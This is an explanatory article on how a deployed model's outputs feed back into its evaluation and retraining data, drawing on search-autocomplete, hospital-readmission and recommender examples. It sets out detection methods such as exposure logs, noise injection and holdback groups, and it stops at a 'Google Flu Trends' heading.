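# When a Deployed Model's Output Contaminates the Data Used to Evaluate It

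## How a model's output gets into its own test data

In machine learning, feedback is the effect of a deployed model's output on data later used to score or retrain that model or its successor. A deployed model is one in ordinary use, whose output reaches people outside the team that built it. The output influences what those people type, click, decide and publish, and records of this activity are often the easiest test data to collect. A score computed on such records is a contaminated metric. It reflects both the model's quality and its influence on the data, and no one can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

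### A worked case

Suppose a search box offers one completion as people type. After some opening letters, 35% of users want query A, 40% want query B and 25% want something else. The model suggests A, which is a worse choice than B because fewer people want it. Everyone who wanted A accepts the suggestion. So do 30% of the other users, perhaps because A is close enough to what they wanted. They make up 19.5% of all users, so the log of submitted queries contains 54.5% A, 28% B and 17.5% other queries.

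An engineer now uses the log to compare two rules, "always suggest A" and "always suggest B". The first rule matches 54.5% of the logged queries and the second matches 28%, even though 35% of users wanted A and 40% wanted B. The worse rule therefore scores higher, and a log ten times as long would narrow the error bars without changing the ranking.

If B had gone live instead, the same 30% acceptance rate would have put B at 58% and A at 24.5%, so in this example whichever suggestion goes live first wins the later evaluation. A much lower acceptance rate would also reverse the ranking. If A is live and a fraction *a* of the other users accept it, A's share is 35 + 65*a* percent and B's is 40(1 − *a*) percent. The shares are equal at *a* = 1/21, so A leads at any acceptance rate above that, which is a little under 5%.

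Some of the people who accepted A may have been glad of it, in which case part of the 19.5 points is real value. We can't measure that part from the log, because its rows are identical for users who wanted A all along, users who came to prefer it and users who settled for it.

*Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (2023) describes an offline evaluation that treats the query the user finally submitted as the ground truth. In *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (2025), Rajan, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that presentation bias affects the score they compute from Walmart's autocomplete logs. Presentation bias is people's tendency to choose what is shown, and what is shown first, regardless of its merit.

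A label is the answer that an evaluator counts as correct, which for the search box is the submitted query. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, defines a label as a description of a piece of data that comes from a human or, as here, from user actions. A test set is a collection of labelled cases, kept out of training, that an evaluator uses to score a model. An offline metric is a score that the evaluator computes from stored data, without showing the model's output to users. An A/B test compares two versions in live use, typically an existing one and a new one, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, and usually gives each to a random share of users. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data, which often includes data collected while the model was in use. An independent test set is test data that people produced without seeing the model's output or being influenced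 by it, which for the search box would mean queries typed with suggestions switched off.

### Four routes

Whether feedback raises or lowers a score depends on how the output got back into the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback by the part of the decision process it alters. Someone judging an evaluation will find it more useful to ask what the people involved did with the output.

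An annotator who approves a label that a model proposed may simply have accepted the suggestion, as people may do in a search box. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how this affects a model's score in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They hired crowdworkers to apply 20 thematic labels to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who saw no suggestions, but the same output reached 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

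The workers do not seem to have been careless, since those given suggestions failed the comprehension checks about as often as those who weren't. The task was subjective, though, and unassisted workers often disagreed. Suggestions probably influence workers less when the right answer is clear.

A contaminated test set can also favour models just for resembling the deployed one. Schroeder and colleagues found that another model, Llama, scored 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels and 0.44 against those of unassisted humans. A model that disagrees with the deployed one loses points for answers that people might have given unprompted. Web search also offers a hint of how much suggestions influence what people do. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) cites a drop of roughly 10% in searches for one offensive query in the year after Google stopped suggesting it, though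 this before-and-after comparison had no control group.

In other systems, the data can be skewed even if the model changes nobody's mind, because people can respond only to what it showed them. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepted them. A recommender gets no clicks on items it never displayed, and an evaluator who treats the missing clicks as lack of interest will mark down any model that would have displayed those items. An item's position also affects whether people click it. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports a small user study of Google results. In the 20 cases where the top result was less relevant than the one below it, people clicked the top result in 7 and the more relevant one in 4.

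The same log can make some recommendations score too high and others too low. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) shows this most clearly, using data from Viadeo, a professional social network that recommended skills for members to add to their profiles. The study scored two rules that could not get better or worse, because each recommended the same five skills to every member. One rule used the five skills that Viadeo's own campaigns had recommended most, and the other used five common skills that the campaigns had never recommended. Over two campaigns, the offline score rose by more than 25% for the promoted skills and fell by 33% for the unpromoted ones. This result combines errors in the log with the effect of acceptance, because members added skills that the site had proposed to them, and real logs will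 often contain both.

People may also drop out of the data. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using it. Test recordings from the remaining users would make the product look better than it is for the population it was meant to serve. Feedback can also correct errors. In one of their simulations, a recommender initially underestimates one group's interest in an item, and the responses it collects gradually remove the error.

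When someone acts on a prediction, the action can change the outcome later used to evaluate the model. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to return within 30 days of discharge, and 60 of them would return if nobody intervened. Staff arrange follow-up appointments, which prevent half of those returns. The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, falls from 60% to 30%. A more effective follow-up programme would lower it further.

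*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a readmission model of this kind. If clinicians tend to treat the patients with high predicted risk, the observed positive predictive value is too low, and the observed negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital) is too high. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures could therefore conclude that the model is failing or that it is performing very well, depending on which figure they report.

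The action can also cause the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts readmission models with models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, so a mistaken prediction enters the data as a correct one. A milder version occurs in lending, where a forecast of default raises the interest rate, which makes default more likely.

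Output can also get into test data after users publish it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes a photo-tagging model whose users post automatically tagged pictures online, where the developer later collects them with their tags. If the model tags a female doctor as a nurse, the collected data records the wrong tag as the correct answer. In the paper's example, photos of women give no clue to whether each is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds are labelled "nurse". The most accurate classifier available therefore labels every photo "nurse". Once its tags make up half of the collection, 83% of the photos are labelled "nurse". An evaluator who scored the classifier before and after would see its accuracy rise from 67% to 83%, although the classifier had not changed.

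With text, the gap between score and quality can become very large. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on clinical notes, then trained each successor only on the previous model's output. Over four rounds, perplexity on authentic notes, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them, rose from 17 to 787. Meanwhile, the models grew more confident about synthetic text, so a test on data resembling their training set would have shown improvement. The experiment added no human-written notes after the start, so it is an extreme case and a poor guide to how fast a real archive would degrade.

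The error changes sign when people still write the labels and only the input is contaminated. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries into hospital records, had seven models summarise each patient's stay, and scored the results against what clinicians had written. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, word overlap with the clinicians' text fell slightly for all seven models, by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points. Planting unconfirmed diagnoses in the records had a more worrying effect for evaluators. The study's main model repeated about a quarter of the planted diagnoses that commonly accompany the patient's condition, but the standard quality scores did not detectably change.

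| What happened to the output | The score is too high when | The score is too low when |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted a suggestion | the scored model made the suggestion, or resembles the one that did | the scored model would have suggested something else |
| People could respond only to what the model showed | the scored model favours items that the deployed one showed | the scored model favours items that the deployed one rarely or never showed |
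| Someone acted on a prediction | the action helped bring the predicted outcome about | the action prevented the predicted outcome |
| Someone published the output and an evaluator collected it | the output returned as labels | the output returned as input, and people wrote the labels |

### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the general name for predictions that alter what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the activity it forecast. The machine-learning version dates from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize"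 performs an apology rather than describing one.

The formal idea is compact. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once θ is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D. Textbook evaluation assumes a single fixed D. If D depends on the model, then for any earlier model φ one can write, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

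The equation is true by arithmetic, and it is useful because it separates two ways of making the total small, called learning and steering. Learning is doing well on the data as they were before θ was deployed. Steering is moving the data to where θ does well, and the bracket measures it. In the search box example, let φ stand for having no suggestions and let the loss be the share of queries that the suggestion misses. "Always suggest A" misses 65% of queries before anyone sees it and 45.5% afterwards, and the difference of 19.5 points is steering. For the readmission model the bracket has the opposite sign, because the follow-up programme makes the predictions less accurate when it works as intended.

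This also shows why a live A/B test, often the best evidence an evaluator has, does not automatically avoid the problem. Suppose half the users get A, half get B, and the test measures how often they submit the suggested query. If 30% of the people who wanted something else accept the suggestion from either model, A scores 54.5% and B scores 58%. Both figures are inflated, but the order is right. If A's suggestions are more tempting and 40% of those people accept them, A's score rises to 61% and A wrongly ranks above B.

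Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the framework as covering any change that deployment causes in the data, while Taori and Hashimoto study a restricted form in which each new example gets its label from either a person or the current model. Much of the theory is about whether repeated retraining settles on a stable model. A stable model looks optimal on the data it produced, as "always suggest A" does on its own log, but a better model may still exist.

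### Leakage and ordinary drift

Test-set leakage also makes test scores misleading, but it is a different problem from feedback. In leakage, test questions and their answers get into the training data, so the model can score well from memory. The labels are still correct, and fresh questions of the same kind would expose the problem. In feedback, the model's output changes the test's labels or the choice of cases. Fresh questions do not help if users answer them with the model's suggestions on screen. The rule "always suggest A" and the two fixed lists at Viadeo had not memorised any test cases, but evaluating them on the logs still gave misleading results. Passing a leakage check therefore does not rule out feedback.

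Drift is harder to separate, because it too is a change in the data over time. Some of it would have happened without the model. Shoppers who type "memo" are more likely to want Memorial Day flowers in the week before the holiday than in October, whatever the search box suggests. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the ageing of a hospital's population, which is an outside change, with a triage system that alters which patients arrive. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call outside change intrinsic drift and change caused by the model performative drift, and note that both can occur in the same data stream.

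Ordinary drift and drift caused by the model call for opposite remedies. Evaluators usually respond to ordinary drift by collecting newer test data, but newer data may also carry more of the model's influence. Data from before deployment is free of that influence but misses real changes that have happened since. De Myttenaere and colleagues decided against using it because they would have lost genuine changes in what users had on their profiles. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that standard drift detectors can't help with this choice because they don't distinguish between the two kinds of drift. An evaluator needs to know how the data would have looked if the model's output had been different, and passive observation seldom shows this. Gower-Winter and colleagues' own detector therefore temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed, alternating pattern and checks whether the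 incoming data follow it.

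## Recording what the model showed and testing for feedback

To find out how much a model has influenced its test data, an evaluator needs a record of what the model showed each person and some random variation in what it showed. The record has to start when the model is deployed, because engineers can rarely rebuild it afterwards.

### The exposure log

An exposure log records what the model showed, to whom, in what position and with what probability, and what the person then did. The log of submitted queries in the search box example records only what the person did. A useful log has the following fields.

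| Field | What an evaluator can't work out without it |
|---|---|
| Event key and time | Which later click, edit or outcome belongs to which output |
| Model version | Which rows a particular model could have influenced |
| Inputs, as the model received them | What another model would have shown in the same situation |
| Items on screen, after any override | Whether a missing click means that the person rejected the item or never saw it |
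| Position of each item | How far placement explains a click |
| Propensity of each item | How often the same person would have seen something else |
| Random assignment, including any noise added | Which people form a fair comparison group |
| Response: accepted, edited or ignored, with the final text | Whether someone clicked the suggestion or typed the same words |

Propensity is the probability that the deployed system showed a given item or took a given action. Suppose a news page puts its model's favourite article on top in two-thirds of visits, and in the rest picks one of ten articles, including the favourite, at random. The favourite's propensity is 70% and every other article's is about 3%. To recover these figures later, an engineer needs to know which article was the favourite at that moment as well as which one appeared. If a system never varies its output, every propensity is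 0 or 1, and the log contains nothing about how people would have responded to the alternatives.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a logging system that Microsoft built for MSN's homepage and other products. The system records the inputs, the choice and its probability when each decision is made, then uses a key to attach the click when it arrives. It waits the same amount of time for every response (ten minutes at MSN), because articles that attract quick clicks would otherwise look better than they are.

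Researchers deliberately corrupted a day of MSN data to measure the damage from bad logging. With correct logs, performance estimates from the training data and later test data agreed to within 5%. The researchers then changed the chosen article in 10% of the training records but kept the old probabilities, as happens when an editor overrides the model and the log keeps only the editor's choice. The two estimates then differed by a factor of 3. They differed by a factor of 8.7 when the log listed the chosen article among the model's inputs. A safe log therefore stores both what the model chose and what the page displayed, and keeps them separate from the inputs.

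Even with a perfect log, an evaluator can't tell which users wanted suggestion A all along and which settled for it. That requires knowing what similar people do when the model shows them something else.

### Why a correlation proves nothing

The correlation between today's logged predictions and tomorrow's is a poor test for feedback. It is almost always high, because a query or a patient has much the same characteristics on both days. Suppose tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 2 across cases, and the part that today's predictions don't explain has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.97, and it could be that high even if nobody had ever seen a prediction.

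Comparing outcomes has the same flaw. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) points out that a classifier is meant to sort cases into groups that differ. Patients whom a model flags as high-risk will return to hospital more often than the others even if nobody reads the flag.

Statistical adjustment doesn't necessarily help either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why with a simple case in which the outcome equals *ax* + *bP*, where *x* is a characteristic of the person, *P* is the prediction and *b* is the prediction's effect. If the model always computes *P* as *cx*, the outcome equals (*a* + *bc*)*x*. The data determine the sum *a* + *bc* but not *b* itself, so a theory in which the prediction has no effect fits equally well, however many cases there are. In a simulation with 200,000 cases, giving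 a statistical model the logged predictions as an extra input worsened its forecasts of outcomes under a new predictor. The extra input became useful once the researchers had added random noise to the predictions.

### Adding noise to live predictions

A test developed at Google also uses random noise. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) illustrates the problem with a classifier that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent. One of its inputs is the expected cost of an ad click. Another team starts fetching more ads for queries with high scores, so more advertisers compete and clicks cost more. The higher cost raises the classifier's next score, and the process repeats. The classifier's builders may not know that the other team uses their scores.

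Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let *P* be today's prediction for a case and *Q* tomorrow's. Write *Q*[*P*] for tomorrow's prediction if the system publishes *P* today, and *Q*[∅] for tomorrow's prediction if it publishes nothing. Then:

feedback = *Q*[*P*] − *Q*[∅]

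Nobody can observe both terms for the same case, since the system either published the prediction or didn't. The test gets around this as follows:

1. Compute *P* for each case and draw a small random number *v* with an average of zero.
2. Publish *P* + *v*, and store *P* and *v* where no other team or system can use them.
3. Compute *Q* for the same cases in the next period.
4. Regress *Q* on *v*, that is, estimate how much *Q* changes on average when *v* is one unit higher.

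Because *v* came from a random number generator, it is unrelated to anything else about the case. It can affect *Q* only if publishing *P* + *v* changed something in the world that the model later took as input. The test therefore does not require a list of the routes that feedback might take. The secrecy in step 2 matters because the test would miss any reaction to the original *P*.

In the simplest version, feedback is proportional to the published prediction, so *Q* = *Q*[∅] + β(*P* + *v*). A slope β of 0.05 would mean that publishing a prediction one unit higher raises the next one by 0.05. The estimate of the slope, and its variance over *n* independent cases, are:

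β̂ = Cov(*Q*, *v*) / Var(*v*)

Var(β̂) ≈ Var(*Q*[*P*]) / (*n* × Var(*v*))

More noise makes the estimate more precise but the published predictions worse. Precision can also be improved without adding more noise, because most of the variation in *Q* is predictable from *P* and the simple regression does not use this information. Let *m*(*P*) be the average of tomorrow's predictions among cases whose prediction today is *P*. Subtracting *m*(*P*) from *Q* before the regression replaces Var(*Q*[*P*]) in the formula with the part of the variance that *P* does not explain.

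#### How many cases the test needs

Suppose there are 100,000 cases and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 2, the simple regression gives a standard error of 2 / (0.1 × √100,000), or about 0.063. If today's predictions leave a residual standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting *m*(*P*) cuts the standard error to about 0.016. Without that step, the same precision would take 16 times as many cases. Raising the noise's standard deviation to 0.25 cuts the standard error further, to about 0.006.

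For a 5% significance test that detects real feedback 80% of the time, the slope must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 cases, the smallest slope that an evaluator can reliably detect is therefore about 0.044 with noise of 0.1, and 0.018 with noise of 0.25. To plan a test, one can turn the formula round:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (natural variance) / (noise variance × β²)

Here natural variance means the variance that today's prediction doesn't explain. Detecting a slope of 0.05 takes about 78,500 cases with noise of 0.1 and about 12,600 with noise of 0.25. Whether users would tolerate the larger noise depends on the product. If the model works in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, noise of 0.1 turns a prediction of 50% into 52.5%, and noise of 0.25 turns it into 56%.

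These figures depend on the cases being independent, and rows in a log often aren't. When Chamandy and colleagues estimated average click costs, treating each search query as independent understated the standard error by about 10%, because one user can make many queries. Treating each click as independent was worse. An evaluator who has 100,000 rows from a few thousand heavy users should calculate the standard error by user.

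The slope shows whether a model's output changes its own later predictions. Someone judging a test set needs to know whether the output changed the labels, and can test this by using the recorded label in place of *Q*. The logic is the same, because random noise can't be related to the label unless the published prediction influenced the label. An evenly split yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the numbers above still apply.

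#### Feedback that isn't proportional

Feedback often has a threshold. Another team might ignore every score below 0.5 and act on every score above it. Wager and colleagues therefore replace β(*P* + *v*) with an unknown function *f*(*P* + *v*). After subtracting *m*(*P*), what remains is:

*Q* − *m*(*P*) = *f*(*P* + *v*) − *f̄*(*P*) + error

*f̄*(*P*) is the average of *f*(*P* + *v*) over all the noise values the system could have drawn. Two cases with the same *P* but different noise give information about *f* at two nearby points, and the regression combines many such small differences into a curve. In practice, the researchers build *f* from smooth pieces, plus a jump at any threshold they already suspect, so ordinary least squares can fit it.

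However, the method uses only differences, so it can't recover the overall level of *f* and would miss feedback that raised every prediction by the same amount. It also assumes that feedback depends only on the published prediction. Under that assumption, a good search result and a terrible one with the same published score would get the same boost, which seems unlikely if users can tell them apart.

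#### How well it worked

The pilot study used real data but simulated feedback. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 data points from a search engine's logs and used half to fit a classifier and the rest for the simulation. They added feedback through half a dozen rules, each of which raised one of the classifier's inputs in the next period if that input was already high and the published prediction was above zero. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including a jump at zero. This was a fairly hard test because the rules broke the assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. But it showed only that the method can find feedback that was deliberately added, and did not measure how much feedback the live search engine had.

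Readers also cannot check the pilot against the sample-size formula, because *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* gives the size of the added noise but not of the natural variation. A reviewer complained about this omission in the reviews published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Wager and colleagues replied that their company had refused to release more detail because spammers could profit from it. The natural standard deviation of 0.5 used above comes from separate, fully artificial simulations in the paper's appendix. Those simulations used 100,000 pairs of predictions and noise of 0.25, and the method fitted all six feedback patterns well, including one with no feedback.

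Removing feedback takes more noise than one might guess from these results. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, estimating and subtracting the feedback each week. With noise of 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones. Noise of 0.7 worked best of the three levels they tried, while 1.3 degraded the predictions without making the correction much steadier.

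### Testing with random predictions

If a model isn't live yet, there is no need to hide small amounts of noise in its output. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning yes-or-no predictions by coin flip while collecting the first labels, then using a chi-squared test to compare the outcomes of the two groups. If an outcome occurs with probability *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, their formula for the number of cases per group, at the 5% level, is:

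*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

This gives about 21 cases per group for outcome rates of 30% and 60%, and about 1,840 for 30% and 33%. These numbers are too low for planning because the expected difference only just reaches the significance threshold, so the test will miss a real effect about half the time. Doubling the group sizes gives roughly 80% power.

Detecting small effects on rare outcomes takes far more data. Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset designed for studying how predictions change outcomes, so they used one from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that had placed some recommendations at random on the left, centre or right of its page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Using all the data, they found an effect of position for menswear (p = 0.014) but none for womenswear (p = 0.87). The menswear effect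 was tiny. The test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records and in 9% of samples of 10,000, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

A negative result from a small test is therefore weak evidence. Effects can also cancel out. If a prediction makes the outcome more likely for some people and less likely for others, the two groups being compared may have the same overall rate. Random predictions also cannot be used where they could do serious harm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that in lending, random predictions would mean assigning interest rates at random, which regulation prohibits.

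### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a randomly chosen share of users or cases that the model's output does not reach. Comparing this group with the rest measures the total effect of the output on the data, including a uniform shift that noise injection would miss. The group also supplies an independent test set, as long as none of the output leaks into it.

Suppose the search box has 100,000 users and the engineer switches suggestions off for a random 5%. Among the 95,000 who still see suggestion A, 54.5% submit it, compared with about 35% of the holdback group. The difference of 19.5 percentage points is the effect of the suggestion, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. B leads A by 5 points among the 5,000 people in the holdback group, with a standard error of 1.2, which is enough to show that B is the better rule. A holdback group of 500 would still be large enough to detect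 the suggestion's effect, but the standard error of B's lead would be 3.9 points, too large to rank the rules with confidence.

A holdback group denies some people a feature that may be useful to them, and in medicine, where those people are patients, this can be a serious objection. Holding back predictions can also be technically difficult. Wager and colleagues chose noise partly because predictions are often built deep into other software, where it may be unclear what should happen if the predictor is off. Engineers can also hold back only the output they know about. If another team copies the scores into its own product, people in the holdback group may still be affected.

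### When the holdback group is affected too

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't keep them separate. Suppose the site also shows everyone a list of popular searches. Each time someone accepts suggestion A, its popularity count rises, until A appears high on the list. Some people in the holdback group who would have searched for B now choose A. If A's share in that group rises from 35% to 41% and B's falls from 40% to 34%, the measured effect of the suggestion shrinks from 19.5 points to 13.5, assuming the other users don't change. The holdback data also now rank A above B, which repeats the original mistake in a test set that was supposed to be independent.

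*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence of this kind of spillover from an experiment on a recommender with millions of users. The experiment promoted recently published content in some countries and left the algorithm unchanged in the others, but the recommender learned from everyone's data. In the unchanged countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. This is a correlation between countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof. But the pattern was nearly absent among the treated countries, which fits the spillover explanation.

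Spillover can even make the worse of two algorithms win an A/B test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses algorithms that must choose between recommending what has worked so far and trying something unfamiliar. An algorithm that rarely experiments may settle on a poor item and, on its own, never correct the mistake. In a test with shared data, it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without having to run them itself, so it appears better. If the worse algorithm instead experiments too much, the test still ranks the two correctly despite the shared data. The same reasoning applies to a holdback group that receives an older recommender, if that recommender keeps learning from everyone's clicks.

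Keeping the data separate is the natural remedy, but it requires a lot of duplication. In Li and colleagues' example, a social network that ranks posts by predicted likes would need two like counts for every post and two sets of trained models. Separation can also create a new bias. A recommender that learns only from a 5% holdback group has less data than the one it is compared with and may perform worse for that reason alone. As a partial solution, Brennan and colleagues describe comparing two groups of equal size, each with its own data, and leaving the remaining users out of the analysis.

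A site can also randomise whole countries or other clusters of similar users, so that most data-sharing happens within a group. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the bias less than keeping the data separate did. It did not deprive either algorithm of data, but the estimates were less precise. A site can also alternate all its users between two versions, which avoids simultaneous data-sharing. But as Li and colleagues point out, someone may see a product under one version and buy it under the other, and demand may change between periods for unrelated reasons, as it does for umbrellas when the rainy season starts.

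Before doing any of this, an evaluator can check whether spillover is a problem by varying the share of users who receive the output. In the search box example, A's share in the holdback group should be the same whether 50% or 95% of the other users see suggestions. If it grows with exposure, the groups are not separate. Ideally, the different shares run at the same time in different regions, so that ordinary drift doesn't confuse the result. For A/B tests between algorithms, Li and colleagues suggest watching overall performance while moving more traffic to the apparent winner. If performance gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

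Noise injection does not avoid spillover. If the noise on one query changes a popularity count that affects thousands of others, the regression cannot trace the effect back to that noise, because each of those queries has its own unrelated noise. The same happens when a model retrains on pooled data. As Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, changing one person's prediction is a different intervention from deploying a new model for everyone. A slope near zero therefore means a prediction has little effect on its own case, but feedback through shared data may still be large.

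### Choosing a method

For suggestions, rankings and other output that a product can do without, a holdback group is usually the best choice. It is easy to explain, captures the whole effect and provides test data that the evaluator can use immediately. The group should be large enough to detect the difference that matters, which in the search box example is the 5-point gap between the rules, not the much larger effect of the suggestion.

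Noise injection is better suited to numerical scores that feed many other systems, particularly if nobody has a full list of those systems. It can run continuously and detect new feedback after a change elsewhere. Its inventors intended it for this use, and they told the NeurIPS reviewers that worries about feedback had already delayed some collaborations between teams. For a model still in development, random predictions give a more powerful test than small noise if wrong predictions are harmless and outcomes arrive quickly.

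Some models change which cases arrive as well as how they turn out, and a test that measures only outcomes will miss the change in arrivals. Gower-Winter and colleagues built their alternating-pattern detector to catch it. The detector replaces the model's predictions with a pattern that divides the range of an input into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, and reverses them after a set period. If more cases start to appear in whichever bands currently receive a certain prediction, the predictions are attracting them. However, users get meaningless predictions throughout the trial.

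Where randomisation is impossible, the exposure log may still contain a natural experiment. If a lender charges a higher rate to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% are almost identical but receive different rates, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff suggests that the higher rate caused it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that such cutoffs can identify a prediction's effect without added noise. The estimate is reliable only near the cutoff unless one assumes that the prediction affects everyone equally, and their experiments used census data with simulated effects. The method also requires the lender to have kept its predictions as well as the repayment records. Text that has already spread across the web usually has no exposure log, so evaluators have to look for marks in the text itself.

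## Test sets from autocomplete and other accepted suggestions

A site can usually tolerate switching autocomplete off for a holdback group. But evaluators may be tempted to use the log of accepted suggestions as the test set because it already exists.

### How an accepted suggestion becomes a label

When someone picks a suggestion, the site stores the letters typed so far (the prefix), the suggestions on screen and the choice. An evaluator can later give a new ranker the same prefix and check how high it places the query the person chose. The usual score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across cases of one divided by the chosen query's position. If the chosen query comes first, second and fourth in three cases, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58.

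Suppose two completions, X and Y, would serve people equally well, and 80% of people take whichever comes first. The deployed ranker puts X first, so X is the "correct" answer in 80% of the log and the deployed ranker's MRR is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9. A ranker that puts Y first is just as good but scores only 0.6 on the same log.

Deleting the accepted suggestions from the log doesn't solve the problem. In the search box example, everyone who wanted A accepted it, so the remaining log would contain no A queries. An evaluator has to select queries by whether the person saw suggestions, not by whether they accepted one.

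### The Walmart study

Rajan and colleagues tried to reduce presentation bias at Walmart by training a ranker partly on queries that people had entered while autocomplete was not active. These queries had no prefixes, so the researchers made artificial ones. They measured the distribution of how many letters autocomplete users type before choosing a query of a given length, then cut each recorded query at a length drawn from that distribution. For example, "black leather jacket" might become "black l". They took candidates for each prefix from the live retrieval system and labeled the full query as correct and the others as wrong.

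The researchers used 12 million events from 30 days of logs, sampled evenly across device types, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained a small neural network on three mixes of data and compared it with a linear ranker the site already used. They calculated MRR separately on held-out autocomplete logs and on prefixes and queries derived from general search logs.

| Training data | Change in MRR, autocomplete logs | Change in MRR, general search logs |
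|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete logs only | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Artificial prefixes only | −2.7% | +1.2% |
| Half of each | +0.6% | +0.2% |

The model trained on each unmixed set did best on the test that most resembled its training data. An engineer with only the autocomplete logs would have chosen the model that did worst on general searches. The even mix was the only one to improve both scores, but the gains were small and the paper gives no margins of error for them. When the mixed model's results are broken down, MRR on the autocomplete logs rose by 0.97% in sessions without an earlier query and by 1.22% in sessions with one. The overall gain should lie between these, but the paper reports 0.6%. The breakdown and the overall figure may come from different runs, in which case differences of half a point don't mean much.

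The general-search metric is less biased, but it isn't an independent test set. Its queries may have come from autocomplete, so some of the right answers are probably accepted suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that many of the prefixes may not match how people use autocomplete. Some queries also come from people who bypass it, such as by pasting in a long query or typing a very short one. Those queries still affect a ranker's score, even though no suggestion would have helped.

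Suggestions can also affect the test in two less obvious ways. The artificial prefix lengths come from live sessions, in which people stop typing when the old ranker shows them something suitable. The new ranker also uses each query's popularity as an input, and past suggestions may have raised that popularity. Clean labels would not remove this influence.

Walmart then ran an A/B test with half the traffic on each ranker. The neural ranker raised MRR by 1.49% on desktop, 1.25% on the mobile website, 0.92% on iOS and 0.79% on Android. Clicks per search and the conversion rate didn't clearly change. The test compared the neural ranker with the linear one, so it can't show which training mix was best. As in the search box example, more tempting suggestions could also have raised MRR. The flat conversion rate is some evidence that the new ranker did no harm, but not that shoppers found better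 products.

Even a perfect record of what people would have typed might be the wrong target. Block, Kidambi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*, point out that people often don't know which query will work best, so a ranker trained to copy them can only become as good as they are. Their method instead scores a suggestion by whether its results would lead to a click or purchase. Suppose a shopper bought an item that was tenth on the results page, and a different query would have put it second. In their simplest model, people are five times as likely to notice the item in second place as in tenth, so the different query gets five times as much credit. This is a form of inverse propensity scoring. The method works on existing logs, but the estimates can become extremely noisy when two queries return very different results.

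### Google Flu Trends

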